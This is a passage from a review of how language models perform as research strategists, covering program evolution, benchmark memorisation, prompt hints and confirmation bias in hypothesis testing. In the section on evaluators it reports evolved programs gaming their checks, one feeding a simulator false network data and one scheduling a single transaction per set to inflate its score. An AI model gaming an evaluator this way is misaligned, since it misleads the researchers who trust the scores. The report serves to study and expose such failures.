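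Claude Opus 5 reads a report on the program's errors and proposes changes to its settings, including the rule that picks the next 96 variants. Most changes must improve predictions in cross-validation on the variants already measured, or the system discards them. It always accepts changes to the selection rule, because existing measurements can't show whether a new batch will be useful.

Before running the main comparison, Zeng and Luo specified how they would judge it. They measured ρ, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings of variants that the system never saw, and transformed it:

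z = ½ ln[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)]

The transformation stretches differences between high correlations. A correlation of 0.54, about the level in this study, becomes 0.60. Giving the model full control scored 0.008 lower than changing the settings at random, with a 95 percent interval from −0.034 to 0.018. The study therefore found no advantage in giving the model control, but it also couldn't show that the two methods were equivalent, because the interval extends beyond the 0.02 margin that Zeng and Luo had set.

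The model did better on a secondary measure, how well the program's top 96 predictions matched the true top tenth of variants. A laboratory looking for the best variants would care more about this measure. The score was 39.1 percent, compared with 35.9 percent for random changes. But fixed selection rules with no other changes scored 38.0 to 38.4 percent, so much of the gain could have come without a language model.

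Consulting Opus 5 repeatedly had no detectable benefit over consulting it once. When it made one recommendation in the first round and then left the settings alone, the secondary score was 39.0 percent, and the ranking score was slightly higher than with six rounds of advice. That one recommendation still used some feedback, because the model had seen a report on the first 96 variants. Replacing the detailed error report with a single number also made almost no difference.

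The explanations that Zeng and Luo reproduce suggest why later reports added so little. Opus 5's first advice was much the same for several different proteins. It recommended penalising complicated fits more heavily because 96 measurements are too few for so many inputs, advice a statistician could give before seeing any results.

The model improved the rankings most when it could change the prediction program but the next variants were always drawn at random. Under those conditions, it scored 0.043 higher than making no changes and did better on 31 of the 36 proteins. Zeng and Luo did not test a one-time recommendation under the same conditions, so repeated feedback might still help there.

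### When the answer was in the training data

A model that has read the results of a screen can name the hits without understanding any biology. In a replay of that screen, its proposals would look like excellent scientific judgement, but they would be weak evidence of how well it would do on a new screen.

The same problem affects causal discovery, where models could complete well-known causal graphs, apparently from memory. If an engine combines the model's statements with the data, it may recover such a graph very accurately. Researchers would count this as discovery because they score the output against the published graph, which the model may have memorized.

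In data mining, the usual safeguard of setting aside part of the data offers no protection against patterns the model has memorised. Suppose the hospital table were a public data set that many papers had analysed. Those papers would have used all 10,000 patients, including any that the hospital later set aside for checking. A memorised pattern would then pass the check, because it is present in those patients too. Even when the data are new, a published finding can be mistaken for a new one, as happened with the link between PIK3CA and TP53 in AutoDiscovery's breast cancer run.

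The best check is to test the model on data it cannot have seen. Roohani and colleagues included one unpublished screen, on the growth of engineered immune cells. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 13.0 percent of the hits in that screen, compared with 6.9 percent for the best competing method. On the five published screens, the model ranged from 11 percent behind the best competitor to 11 percent ahead. Memorised results can't explain why its lead was largest on the unpublished screen, though a single screen is weak evidence.

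A late publication date helps only if it is later than the model's training data. The test screens in *Biology-in-the-loop* date from after 2021, which keeps them separate from the screens used to train the small network. But the language models were trained on much more recent text, which may describe some of the test screens. If so, part of the 90 percent that remained without labels came from memory of those experiments.

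Comparing true feedback with shuffled feedback doesn't rule out memorisation either. Wainrib and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have been trained on analyses of the imaging data, which would inflate the score the models get without seeing any results. True hits, unlike shuffled ones, could also help a model recognise a published data set and recall more of it, so some of the gain from true feedback could come from better recall.

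A hospital that can't obtain unseen data can at least ask the model, before the search, to describe the table from memory and predict the findings. The hospital can also run the search on an altered copy of the table. If it swaps "yes" and "no" in the column for living alone, the engine will report the opposite pattern. A model that learns from the results should then change its proposals, while one that relies on memory will keep recommending the pattern from the original table.

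## How much is due to the search procedure and the problem set-up?

Researchers can also keep the language model fixed and change something else, such as the rule for reusing earlier results, the split of the budget, the prompt wording or the problem definition. Most such studies concern program evolution, a search in which the strategist writes computer programs and an evaluator scores them.

### Program evolution

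A standard exercise is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The model writes a program that outputs 26 centres and radii. The evaluator runs it, rejects the result if any circles overlap or cross the edge, and otherwise adds up the radii. The system stores the program and its score in an archive. It then picks a high-scoring program as the parent and puts it in a prompt requesting a better version, often with a few other programs for inspiration. This process repeats, and low-scoring programs drop out.

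The method became well known through Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in 2024, which found new mathematical constructions. The company's 2025 system, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole code bases. It raised the best known total for the circles from 2.634 to 2.63586. AlphaEvolve is not public, so most comparisons use open systems built on the same idea, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. These systems have many parts, and a discovery by the whole system doesn't show which parts were necessary.

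### Plain sampling at the same price

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared the evolutionary method ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler procedures on nine mathematical problems, using Gemini 2.5 models and spending $20 per method on each problem. Random sampling uses the model to generate programs independently and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates 20 programs at a time. From the second batch on, each prompt includes three programs chosen at random from those in the previous batch that ran successfully, regardless of score.

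Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. All three methods tied on two of these problems. In a problem about how many spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, but mathematicians already knew of an arrangement with 592. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so another run might have changed some results. Its one clear lead was on the second autocorrelation inequality, where it reached 0.8955 (higher is better). Sequential sampling reached 0.8795 and random sampling 0.8739, both below the 0.8892 known before AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve's archive and selection rules may have helped on that problem, but they brought no consistent advantage across the nine.

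Random sampling did worse in ten Kaggle competitions. It matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such contests, on only two, while sequential sampling did so on six. First attempts at these tasks almost never ran without errors, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a debugging step to both simple procedures. The search therefore needed some feedback, but not an elaborate way of choosing which earlier attempts to build on.

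### Spending the budget

A team with money for 8,000 proposals could pay for one very long run or 40 runs of 200. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolution systems 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 proposals per run. They then calculated what smaller budgets would have found. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud data centres, the order of the systems changed with the number of runs. (The scores are multiplied by 1,000, and higher is better.)

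| System | Average of one run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

A researcher who ran each system once would probably have preferred AdaEvolve, while one who did 40 runs would have chosen EvoX. But part of this reversal may be an artefact, because a later audit by the same team found that the top EvoX program on Cloudcast had made its plans look cheap by giving the simulator false network data. A smaller reversal between the same two systems occurred on a geometry problem whose evaluator checks outputs properly, so single runs can still mislead.

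The audit comes from a second paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), which argues against comparing search methods by their number of proposals. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. An evolution prompt contains the parent and part of the archive, so one proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. A comparison with equal numbers of proposals therefore gave evolution about six times as many tokens.

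Given the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, all on the geometry problem, it won by 23 to 28 percent. That problem asks for points in a triangle such that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible, and editing a good program kept leading to better ones. Evolution was still improving at the end of the comparison, when sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks, so larger budgets would probably favour evolution more.

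### Editing the best candidate so far

In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) used 1,750 runs to test which part of evolution produces the gains when they do occur. In most of their tasks, the strategist improves the instructions for another model. In one task, that model must send customer messages to the right one of six departments, but the initial instructions don't name the departments. The strategist sees examples that the other model got wrong, with the correct answers, and rewrites the instructions. Each proposal edits the initial instructions in one version of the search, and the best instructions found so far in the other.

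Editing the best candidate instead of the initial instructions raised accuracy on new examples by an average of 0.238 across seven tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, because improvements accumulate. A proposal that starts from the initial instructions has to fix everything at once, and under the simplest feedback rule the system shows the strategist the same four failures every time. When the strategist edits the best candidate, the system shows it four other failures once the instructions cover the first four.

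Richer feedback didn't make up for losing access to the best instructions found so far. Average accuracy was 0.789 when the strategist received a summary of all the failures but had to start from the initial instructions, compared with 0.946 when it saw only four failures at a time but could edit the best instructions. Using GPT-4.1 instead of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini as strategist didn't help either, changing average accuracy on three tasks by between −0.069 and +0.002. However, these two models are closely related, and *LLMZero* found much larger differences between Claude models.

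The tasks also suited accumulation, because Yang and Shi built most of them around rules that the strategist had to collect piece by piece. On two public benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.088, and nearly all of it came from one benchmark.

A comparison on programming contests seems to contradict this. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 600,000 tokens, about $4, for each of 40 problems. In independent refinement, the model writes a program, revises it for up to five more turns using test results, and then starts over. FlashEvolve, the researchers' own system, starts most later attempts from the best program so far.

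| Procedure | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples, no revision | 96 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, adapted | 27 | 1402 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1542 |

Refinement clearly helped, but starting new attempts from the best program had no detectable benefit. These results conflict less than they seem to, because independent refinement already edits its own best program within each attempt, and that editing is what helped in Yang and Shi's experiment.

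ShinkaEvolve did poorly partly because its long prompts left enough tokens to test only a few programs. With twice the tokens, it tested more programs than FlashEvolve and still scored lower, so the number of programs was not the only reason. Xu and colleagues used their own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve, which may not perform as well as the original. The advantage of refinement over independent sampling was also much less certain on two other sets of problems.

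*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports a similar result for a system modelled on the scientific method. For each program, the model had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, run the test and explain any difference. The system wrote a program for finding recurring DNA patterns that outperformed a standard tool. Smith then tested ten variants of this loop, and seven failed to beat single attempts from the same model and prompt. The full version did worse than those single attempts while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The best variant's prompt contained only the problem, the required interface and the last attempt. This is one author's study of one problem, but the result is striking because Smith had expected the opposite.

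### Where evolution kept improving

Evolutionary search did better in a study of mobile networks. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write programs that divide a network's capacity among several services. Each run had 64 proposals. They scaled the results so that a simple fixed rule scored 0 percent and a controller with perfect knowledge of the current signal scored 100 percent.

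| Method | Score on new data |
|---|---|
| Independent prompts | 16.3% |
| Evolution from scratch | 32.1% |
| Evolution starting from the simple fixed rule | 51.0% |
| Rule written by an expert | 58.9% |
| Evolution starting from the expert's rule | 64.9% |

Results from independent prompting improved little after the first few draws, while evolution kept finding better programs. Both methods were given the same number of proposals. Equal token budgets would have given independent prompting more attempts, but its results had nearly levelled off, so the extra attempts might not have closed the gap. The average difference between the methods was about as large as the variation between runs of the same method, so comparing a single run of each could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

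The starting program made an even larger difference than evolution did. Adding the simple fixed rule raised the score by 18.9 points, although that rule scores 0 by itself. The rule contained a formula, missing from the prompt, for how much data each share of the network can carry at a given signal quality, so the researchers had in effect given the model engineering knowledge.

Some models also make better use of an evolutionary loop than others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran the same loop with 15 models on eight tasks and collected about 72,000 candidate solutions. Models that did equally well on single attempts sometimes had very different final results. The successful models made frequent small improvements near solutions that already worked, while the weaker ones jumped between very different solutions. Novelty alone did not predict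 the final result, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-5's larger departures on Kaggle were no more likely to help than smaller ones.

To measure this tendency, Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a model's proposal beat its parent. A statistical model based on single-attempt ability and the size of each edit explained 20 percent of the variation in final results. Adding how often proposals beat their parents raised this to 37 percent. The reasoning is partly circular, since a run reaches a high score by improving on parents. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers paired models with similar single-attempt ability and let the one that was worse at refining make some of the proposals. Results fell sharply on two tasks and less consistently on a third. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so their ranking is out of date, but the distinction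 between solving a problem once and improving a solution probably still matters.

### Changing the problem

All of these procedures search within a problem that people have defined. One of the nine problems in Gideoni and colleagues' comparison concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. For a certain class of functions, mathematicians have proved that

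A(f) × A(f̂) ≥ C

for some positive constant C, whose exact value is unknown. Any suitable function gives an upper limit on C, so a lower product is better. An earlier paper had considered functions of the form

f(x) = [α₀H₀(z) + α₁H₄(z) + α₂H₈(z) + α₃H₁₂(z)] e^(−πx²), with z = √(2π) x

where each H is a standard polynomial of the degree shown and the α's are numbers to choose. Such a function is its own Fourier transform, so the evaluator only has to find A(f) and square it. The earlier paper had reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple procedures all improved this to 0.3521.

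Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials instead of four and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple procedures reached 0.3482. Changing the formulation improved the result about 20 times as much as search had within the old formulation. This was the only problem they improved by reformulating it. For three others, they narrowed the search space and every method did worse, which is less surprising.

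When the evaluator can check each candidate exactly, as in theorem proving, widening the search space only uses more of the search budget. In data mining, it can also produce more false positives.

### Hints in the prompt

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes the best known total and several suggestions, such as placing larger circles near the middle. ShinkaEvolve matched its best published result in all three runs with these hints and in one of three without them. This is weak evidence that the hints help, because a difference at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about one time in five even if they had no effect. The same hints made both simple procedures slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve in particular tends to make.

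The network study offers firmer evidence. When a service's signal is too weak to reach its guaranteed speed, a good controller gives most of the capacity to other services. When the prompt stated the facts about the network confidently, 13 of the first 20 programs included such a rule. With more cautious wording, only 3 of 20 did. No wording produced the right threshold for applying the rule; the model found that threshold only through evolution.

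Yang and Shi found an even larger effect from adding one sentence, in which they told the strategist to copy any facts revealed by the feedback, such as the exact category names, into the instructions. On a public benchmark of banking questions, this raised accuracy from 0.372 to 0.856. On a benchmark about translation errors, where the instructions already listed every category, it lowered accuracy from 0.653 to 0.592. A hint can therefore matter more than the choice of search procedure on one task but reduce accuracy on another.

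A hint can also contain part of the discovery. In *X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a program with several options at certain points, and a separate algorithm tries the combinations. One call to the model can therefore produce many programs, and one program in the study allowed about 10¹⁵ combinations. The system improved the known limits in two mathematical problems. For both, the prompt mentioned that the score depends on relationships between neighbouring and mirrored positions, so the people who wrote it had already noticed a useful symmetry. Zhai and colleagues found that this hint greatly helped the search, while the model's general ability made little difference as long as it followed instructions.

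### What the evaluator accepts

A more thorough search is also more likely to find mistakes in the evaluator. One task that Oved and colleagues used is to schedule three sets of 100 transactions so that they finish as quickly as possible. The evaluator checked that the listed transactions formed a valid order, but not that all 100 in each set were included. AdaEvolve's highest-scoring program scheduled only one transaction from each set and scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled every transaction scored 4,386.

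Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this trick, so a single run would have missed it 95 percent of the time. AdaEvolve appeared to beat independent sampling by a factor of five until Oved and colleagues checked for missing transactions, after which its lead was 2 percent.

Noisy scores can mislead a search even when the evaluator has no such flaw. Gideoni and colleagues compared searches for the best way to combine several calls to a small language model when answering competition mathematics questions. The searches tested each design on only 30 questions, three times each, and kept the one with the highest accuracy. On the next year's questions, the winning designs lost more than 10 percentage points. Asking the small model several times and taking the most common answer lost about 5 points and did better than all of them. The new questions were probably harder, but the winning designs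 also did worse when the researchers retested them on the original questions, which shows that the searches had partly selected for luck.

In the hospital search, people choose the target, the columns, the score and the prompt before the strategist proposes anything. These choices may shape the findings more than the strategist does. Two hospitals could give the same model identical tables and get different groups of patients because only one analyst's prompt mentioned living alone. A hospital comparing two strategists should give both the same columns, score, hints and number of tokens. Otherwise, it may credit a model with knowledge that came from the person who wrote the prompt.

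## Does the model look for evidence against its own hypotheses?

If an analyst's prompt mentions living alone, the strategist will probably start from the hypothesis that patients who live alone come back more often. The tests it proposes next determine whether the search can expose a mistake in that hypothesis. Confirmation bias means choosing, reading or reporting evidence in a way that favours a hypothesis already held. It can distort how an analyst specifies a statistical model or writes up the results and, earlier, the choice of what to test.

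### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason published the best-known experiment on this choice. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to discover it. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fit the rule.

Suppose a participant guesses that each number must be 2 more than the one before. She tries 6-8-10, 1-3-5 and 20-22-24, and hears yes each time. She grows more confident, but her guess is wrong. Wason's rule was any three increasing numbers, so every set that fits her guess also fits the rule, and more tests of this kind would never reveal the mistake. Then she tries 2-4-7. If her guess were right, the answer would be no. The answer is yes, so she has to give up her guess.

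Her first three proposals were agreeing tests, meaning they fit her guess, and the last was a conflicting test, meaning it did not. As Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Failing to Falsify*, only 6 of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule. Those six averaged 1.79 conflicting tests for every agreeing test, and the others averaged 0.24.

### When an agreeing test can refute a guess

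Klayman and Ha (1987) make the standard objection to Wason's interpretation in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They argue that people who mostly run agreeing tests aren't necessarily avoiding evidence against their guess, because an agreeing test can also show that the guess is wrong, depending on how the guess relates to the true rule. The table compares the guess "each number is 2 more than the last" with different true rules.

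| True rule | The guess is | Agreeing test that refutes it | Conflicting test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | None | 2, 4, 7 (yes) |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1, 3, 5 (no) | None |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1, 3, 5 (no) | 4, 6, 2 (yes) |

Wason's task has the structure of the first row, where only conflicting tests can help, but only agreeing tests can help when the true rule is narrower than the guess. Klayman and Ha consider agreeing tests a good general strategy under realistic conditions, though it can lead to systematic errors.

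The same distinction applies to the hospital. Suppose the strategist's hypothesis is that readmission is high among patients who live alone and take ten or more medicines. If the real pattern covers everyone who takes that many medicines, the hypothesis is too narrow, and checking women in the group, then men, then the over-75s will seem to confirm it each time. If the real pattern covers only those in the group who have kidney disease, the hypothesis is too broad, and splitting the group by kidney disease will show this. Since nobody can tell beforehand whether the hypothesis is too narrow or too broad, the strategist should propose tests both inside and outside the group.

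### Language models on Wason's task

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of the task to eleven model configurations. Six used extended reasoning, in which the model writes out its working before answering, and five did not. Three Qwen3 models were tested both ways. Each configuration played 80 episodes of up to 45 turns. An episode began with three numbers that fit four rules, including the hidden one. For example, 97, 67, 37 are all prime, all positive and in descending order. At each turn the model stated its current guess, proposed a test and received a yes or no.

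The researchers measured confirmation bias by dividing the number of tests that conflicted with the model's hypothesis by the number that agreed with it, so a lower ratio means more bias. Every configuration favoured agreeing tests, with ratios from 0.14 to 0.72. The success rate ranged from 6 percent for the smallest model without extended reasoning to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a ratio of 0.66. Across models and prompts, higher ratios were associated with higher success rates.

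The ratio is an imperfect measure, however. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved more episodes (41 percent instead of 33), but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Some hidden rules were also narrow. If the rule is "all cube numbers" and a model that guesses "all odd" tests 3, 5, 7, the answer "no" refutes its guess, yet this useful test is counted as a sign of bias. The success rate is also generous, because an episode counted as solved if the model named the right rule at any turn, even if it later switched to a different one.

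*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) recorded how each of a model's guesses related to the true rule. The rule is a category such as "animal", and the model first sees three examples from a narrower category, such as vertebrates. Twelve models played 100 games each, with up to 20 turns per game. GPT-5.2 had the highest success rate, 75 percent, and only 27 percent of its tests fit its current guess. Among models without extended reasoning, the highest success rate was 41 percent, and between 66 and 82 percent of their tests fit their current guess.

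A conflicting test doesn't always refute a wrong guess. If the guess is "vertebrates" and the model tests three kinds of chair, the answer is no, as the guess predicts. Testing three insects would have produced a yes and exposed the mistake. The best model on this measure, GPT-OSS-20B, refuted its guess with 59 percent of its tests, while Llama 4 Maverick did so with 18 percent.

Models that ran more tests that fit their own guesses solved fewer games (correlation −0.78). This is partly because Bertolazzi and colleagues designed the games so that the first guess would usually be too narrow. A model can also fail because it never thinks of the right category, and then no choice of tests will help. In 23 of the 25 games that GPT-5.2 lost, it at some point tried a rule about spelling, such as all the words starting with the same letter. However, lost games ran for all 20 turns, which left more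 time for odd guesses.

### Prompts and training

Psychologists have found two ways to help people with Wason's task, and Jhaveri and colleagues turned both into prompts. One is an instruction to pick a feature of the example and test a set of numbers with the opposite feature. It comes from *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, in which Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023) found that a short training session helped more people discover the rule, and sooner. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025) nearly doubled people's success rate with a simple prompt.

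The other prompt asks for two complementary rules, one for sets called DAX and one for all other sets, called MED. The feedback is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". According to Klayman and Ha, people given these labels ran even fewer conflicting tests than usual but solved the task much more often. They treated the DAX and MED rules as separate hypotheses and ran agreeing tests of each. An agreeing test of the MED rule is also a conflicting test of the DAX rule.

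| Average success | No added instruction | Opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six configurations with extended reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five configurations without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |

With extended reasoning, the average for the two prompts was 56 percent, a substantial improvement from adding a few sentences. Without extended reasoning, neither prompt reliably changed the ratio of conflicting to agreeing tests, and asking for two rules lowered success. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 33 to 10 percent, and all its remaining successes were first guesses, made before any test. The two-rule prompt could also make a strong model do worse on some rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 13 of 15 episodes about odd and even numbers without the prompt but only 8 with it.

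Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to run such tests without being told to. They collected the tests that Qwen3-32B proposed under the opposites prompt and trained the same model to produce them under the ordinary prompt. Its success on new number rules rose from 41 to 64 percent. The training also raised its success from 57 to 77 percent on a different task, in which the model must work out which objects turn on a machine and whether one of them is enough. Giving the untrained model the opposites prompt worked better on that task (86 percent). The smaller Qwen3-8B, trained in the same way, showed no clear improvement on the machine task.

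A further check suggests that running more conflicting tests is not enough. The researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests and five guesses. Without the opposites prompt, the models named the right rule in 69 to 79 percent of episodes. Five different random guesses from a list of twelve would include it 42 percent of the time. The prompt roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models but raised their success rates by only 0 and 2 percentage points. A model with a list of alternatives needs tests that distinguish between them, and a test that conflicts with the rule it favours may not do that.

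### Models that search for documents

In practice, unlike in Wason's task, a strategist often receives a hypothesis from a person and reads a long record of earlier work. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied ten models that used a search tool to answer questions about invented people and events. For each question on confirmation bias, three documents supported the right answer and three supported a wrong one. In one version, the user only asked the question. In another, the user also named the wrong person, saying in effect, "I believe it's this person, but I'm not sure. Can you check?"

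Xiao and Yu measure confirmation bias as the accuracy lost when the user makes this wrong suggestion. This differs from favouring one's own hypothesis, because a model may go along with the user out of deference. They also tried having the model state its first guess before searching, which had no clear effect on eight of the nine models they could compare and made the ninth more accurate. The next table's large differences between models are therefore in how they handle a user's suggestion.

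| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Search returned opposing evidence, without → with suggestion | Model opened opposing evidence, without → with suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% |
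| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no detectable accuracy. Claude Fable 5 returned too many empty answers for a fair comparison.

The two GPT models rarely found the opposing documents after the user suggested a wrong name, probably because the search tool ranked documents by matching words and so mostly returned documents about the suggested person. The share of Luna's searches that contained the suggested name rose from 14 to 79 percent. With a tool that ranks by meaning, the models might miss fewer of the opposing documents. When Sol did open an opposing document, it never adopted the wrong answer. MiniMax usually opened one but still gave the wrong name in 45 percent of those cases, compared with 23 percent when the user suggested no one.

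These differences explain why the same instruction affected the models so differently. Xiao and Yu told six of the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. After a wrong suggestion, this instruction raised accuracy by 40 points for Sol, 30 for Luna and GLM-5, and 23 for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax opened opposing documents more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. A team that adds such an instruction should therefore check the final answers, since counting how much opposing evidence the model has read could be misleading.

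A record of failed work can also make a model less likely to change direction. In another set of questions, Xiao and Yu filled the prompt with either ten earlier searches that led nowhere or a record of the same length about irrelevant documents. Qwen3-Next moved to a productive line of search in 87 percent of trials after the irrelevant record, but in only 23.5 percent after the failed searches. Seven other models also switched less often after the failed searches, by 4 to 17 percentage points, and MiniMax showed no change. It made no detectable difference whether the prompt described the earlier work as the model's own or as another assistant's, so the effect doesn't seem to come from a preference for the model's own ideas.

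The order of results also mattered. When the search tool listed a document supporting the wrong answer above one supporting the right answer, nine models adopted the wrong answer 8 to 66 points more often than when the order was reversed. An engine that always lists its highest-scoring groups first could influence the strategist in a similar way.

### One query that separates two explanations

A system can require at least two explanations and look for a query on which their predictions differ, rather than ask the strategist to doubt its preferred hypothesis. In the hospital data, 800 patients live alone and take ten or more medicines, and 30 percent of them were readmitted. Suppose another 1,200 patients take that many medicines but live with others, and the engine has not yet reported their readmission rate.

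One explanation is that taking many medicines raises the risk of readmission, whether or not the patient lives alone. All 2,000 patients who take ten or more medicines should then be readmitted at a rate of 30 percent. That accounts for 600 of the 1,500 readmissions and leaves 900 among the other 8,000 patients, a rate of 11 percent. The second explanation is that patients miss doses when they have many medicines and nobody at home to help. Only the 800 patients in that situation should then have a raised rate, and the remaining 1,260 readmissions should be spread evenly over the other 9,200 patients, a rate of 14 percent.

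| Query | Medicines alone | Missed doses |
|---|---|---|
| Women who live alone and take ten or more medicines | 30% | 30% |
| Patients who live alone and take fewer than ten | 11% | 14% |
| Patients who live with others and take ten or more | 30% | 14% |

A strategist that held the missed-doses hypothesis might well propose the first query, whose result would support both explanations equally. The second query is a conflicting test because it covers patients outside the group, but the two predictions are only about 2 points apart. The third separates the explanations clearly. Among 1,200 patients, the missed-doses explanation predicts about 164 readmissions and the other predicts 360, so a result of 348 would be strong evidence against missed doses.

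That result would not show that the medicines cause the readmissions. Sicker patients take more medicines, so an explanation based on how ill they are would predict the same number. A result of 22 percent would fit neither explanation and might mean that medicines and living alone both matter. The query can only distinguish between explanations that someone has proposed.

### Choosing experiments by disagreement

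Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, built this principle into a system that looks for the hidden law behind a simulated experiment. A small language model suggests up to 20 hypotheses, and a program groups those with the same mathematical form. A larger model, GPT-4o mini, uses them to write a main hypothesis and several alternatives, and names the ranges of settings worth exploring. The program then scores possible experiments within those ranges:

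D(x) = standard deviation of log₁₀ f₁(x), log₁₀ f₂(x), …, log₁₀ f_K(x)

Here x is an experiment, K is the number of hypotheses, and f₁(x) to f_K(x) are the results the hypotheses predict. If they all predict the same result, D is zero. For the three hospital queries, D is 0, 0.04 and 0.17, so the program would choose the third. After each result, the system updates its hypotheses. Once the leading hypothesis stays stable when the program refits it to random resamples of the data, the system starts measuring that law more precisely.

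Kabra and colleagues tested the system on altered laws of physics, the speed of enzyme reactions, and networks of genes that switch one another on and off. It recovered the correct form of 67.6 percent of the physics laws, compared with 24.5 percent for the best competing method. It recovered 31.1 percent of the gene networks exactly, compared with 6.7 percent. Removing the disagreement rule substantially lowered performance on all three tasks.

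One competing method resembles the loop without the language model. It also picks the experiment on which its hypotheses disagree most, but it takes those hypotheses from a fixed library written by people. It scored only 11.1 percent on the physics laws, probably because the library didn't contain the altered laws. Choosing experiments this way can't find a law that is not among the candidates, and a language model can help by supplying unusual ones.

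The result for enzyme reactions is harder to interpret. LLM-AutoSciLab scored 35.1 percent overall and the fixed library 31.6 percent, but the reported percentages are consistent with 57 tasks for LLM-AutoSciLab and only 38 for the library. The library did better on easy tasks, which use textbook laws, apparently solving 7 of 9 while LLM-AutoSciLab solved 5. They did about equally well on medium tasks. LLM-AutoSciLab solved 43 percent of the hard tasks and the library none, but the library seems to have faced only three of them.

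All these scores may also be too high because, at the end of a run, the system keeps an earlier equation if it matched the true law clearly better than the final one. This comparison is possible in a simulator but not in a laboratory, where nobody knows the true law.

The main tests also had no measurement noise. When Kabra and colleagues added some, exact recovery of the gene networks dropped sharply even at moderate noise levels. Hospital data are noisy too, and D does not depend on how many patients a query covers. If only 20 patients lived with others and took ten or more medicines, the two explanations would predict about 6 and 3 readmissions, and a result of 4 or 5 would fit either. A data-mining version of the rule would have to weigh the disagreement between predictions against the size of the group.

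## Can a prior belief steer an analysis that passes review?

Even when a query can separate two explanations, there may be many reasonable ways to analyse the results. Suppose the hospital asks only whether patients who live alone are readmitted more often than similar patients who don't. Someone still has to decide whether to count planned readmissions, whether to exclude patients who died within 30 days, and whether to exclude those who went to a nursing home. There might also be three reasonable ways to adjust for age and four reasonable lists of illnesses to adjust for. These choices allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 96 analyses, and a competent statistician could defend any of them.

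If living alone makes no difference, an analyst who picks one of the 96 analyses in advance has about a 5 percent chance of a false positive. An analyst who runs them all and reports the most convincing one has a higher chance, though lower than the 99 percent that independent tests would give, because all the analyses use the same patients. The second analyst's report describes one ordinary analysis with a small p-value, and a reader who checks every step will find no mistake.

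This can happen without any dishonesty. In 2013, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named the problem the "garden of forking paths". They argued that a p-value can be invalid even if the analyst runs only one test, when the data influenced the choice of test. Human experts also analyse the same data differently. In a 2018 study, 29 teams received the same data on soccer referees and red cards. Twenty teams found significant evidence that referees penalised darker-skinned players more often, and nine did not (recounted in Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*).

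### Opposite beliefs about the same data

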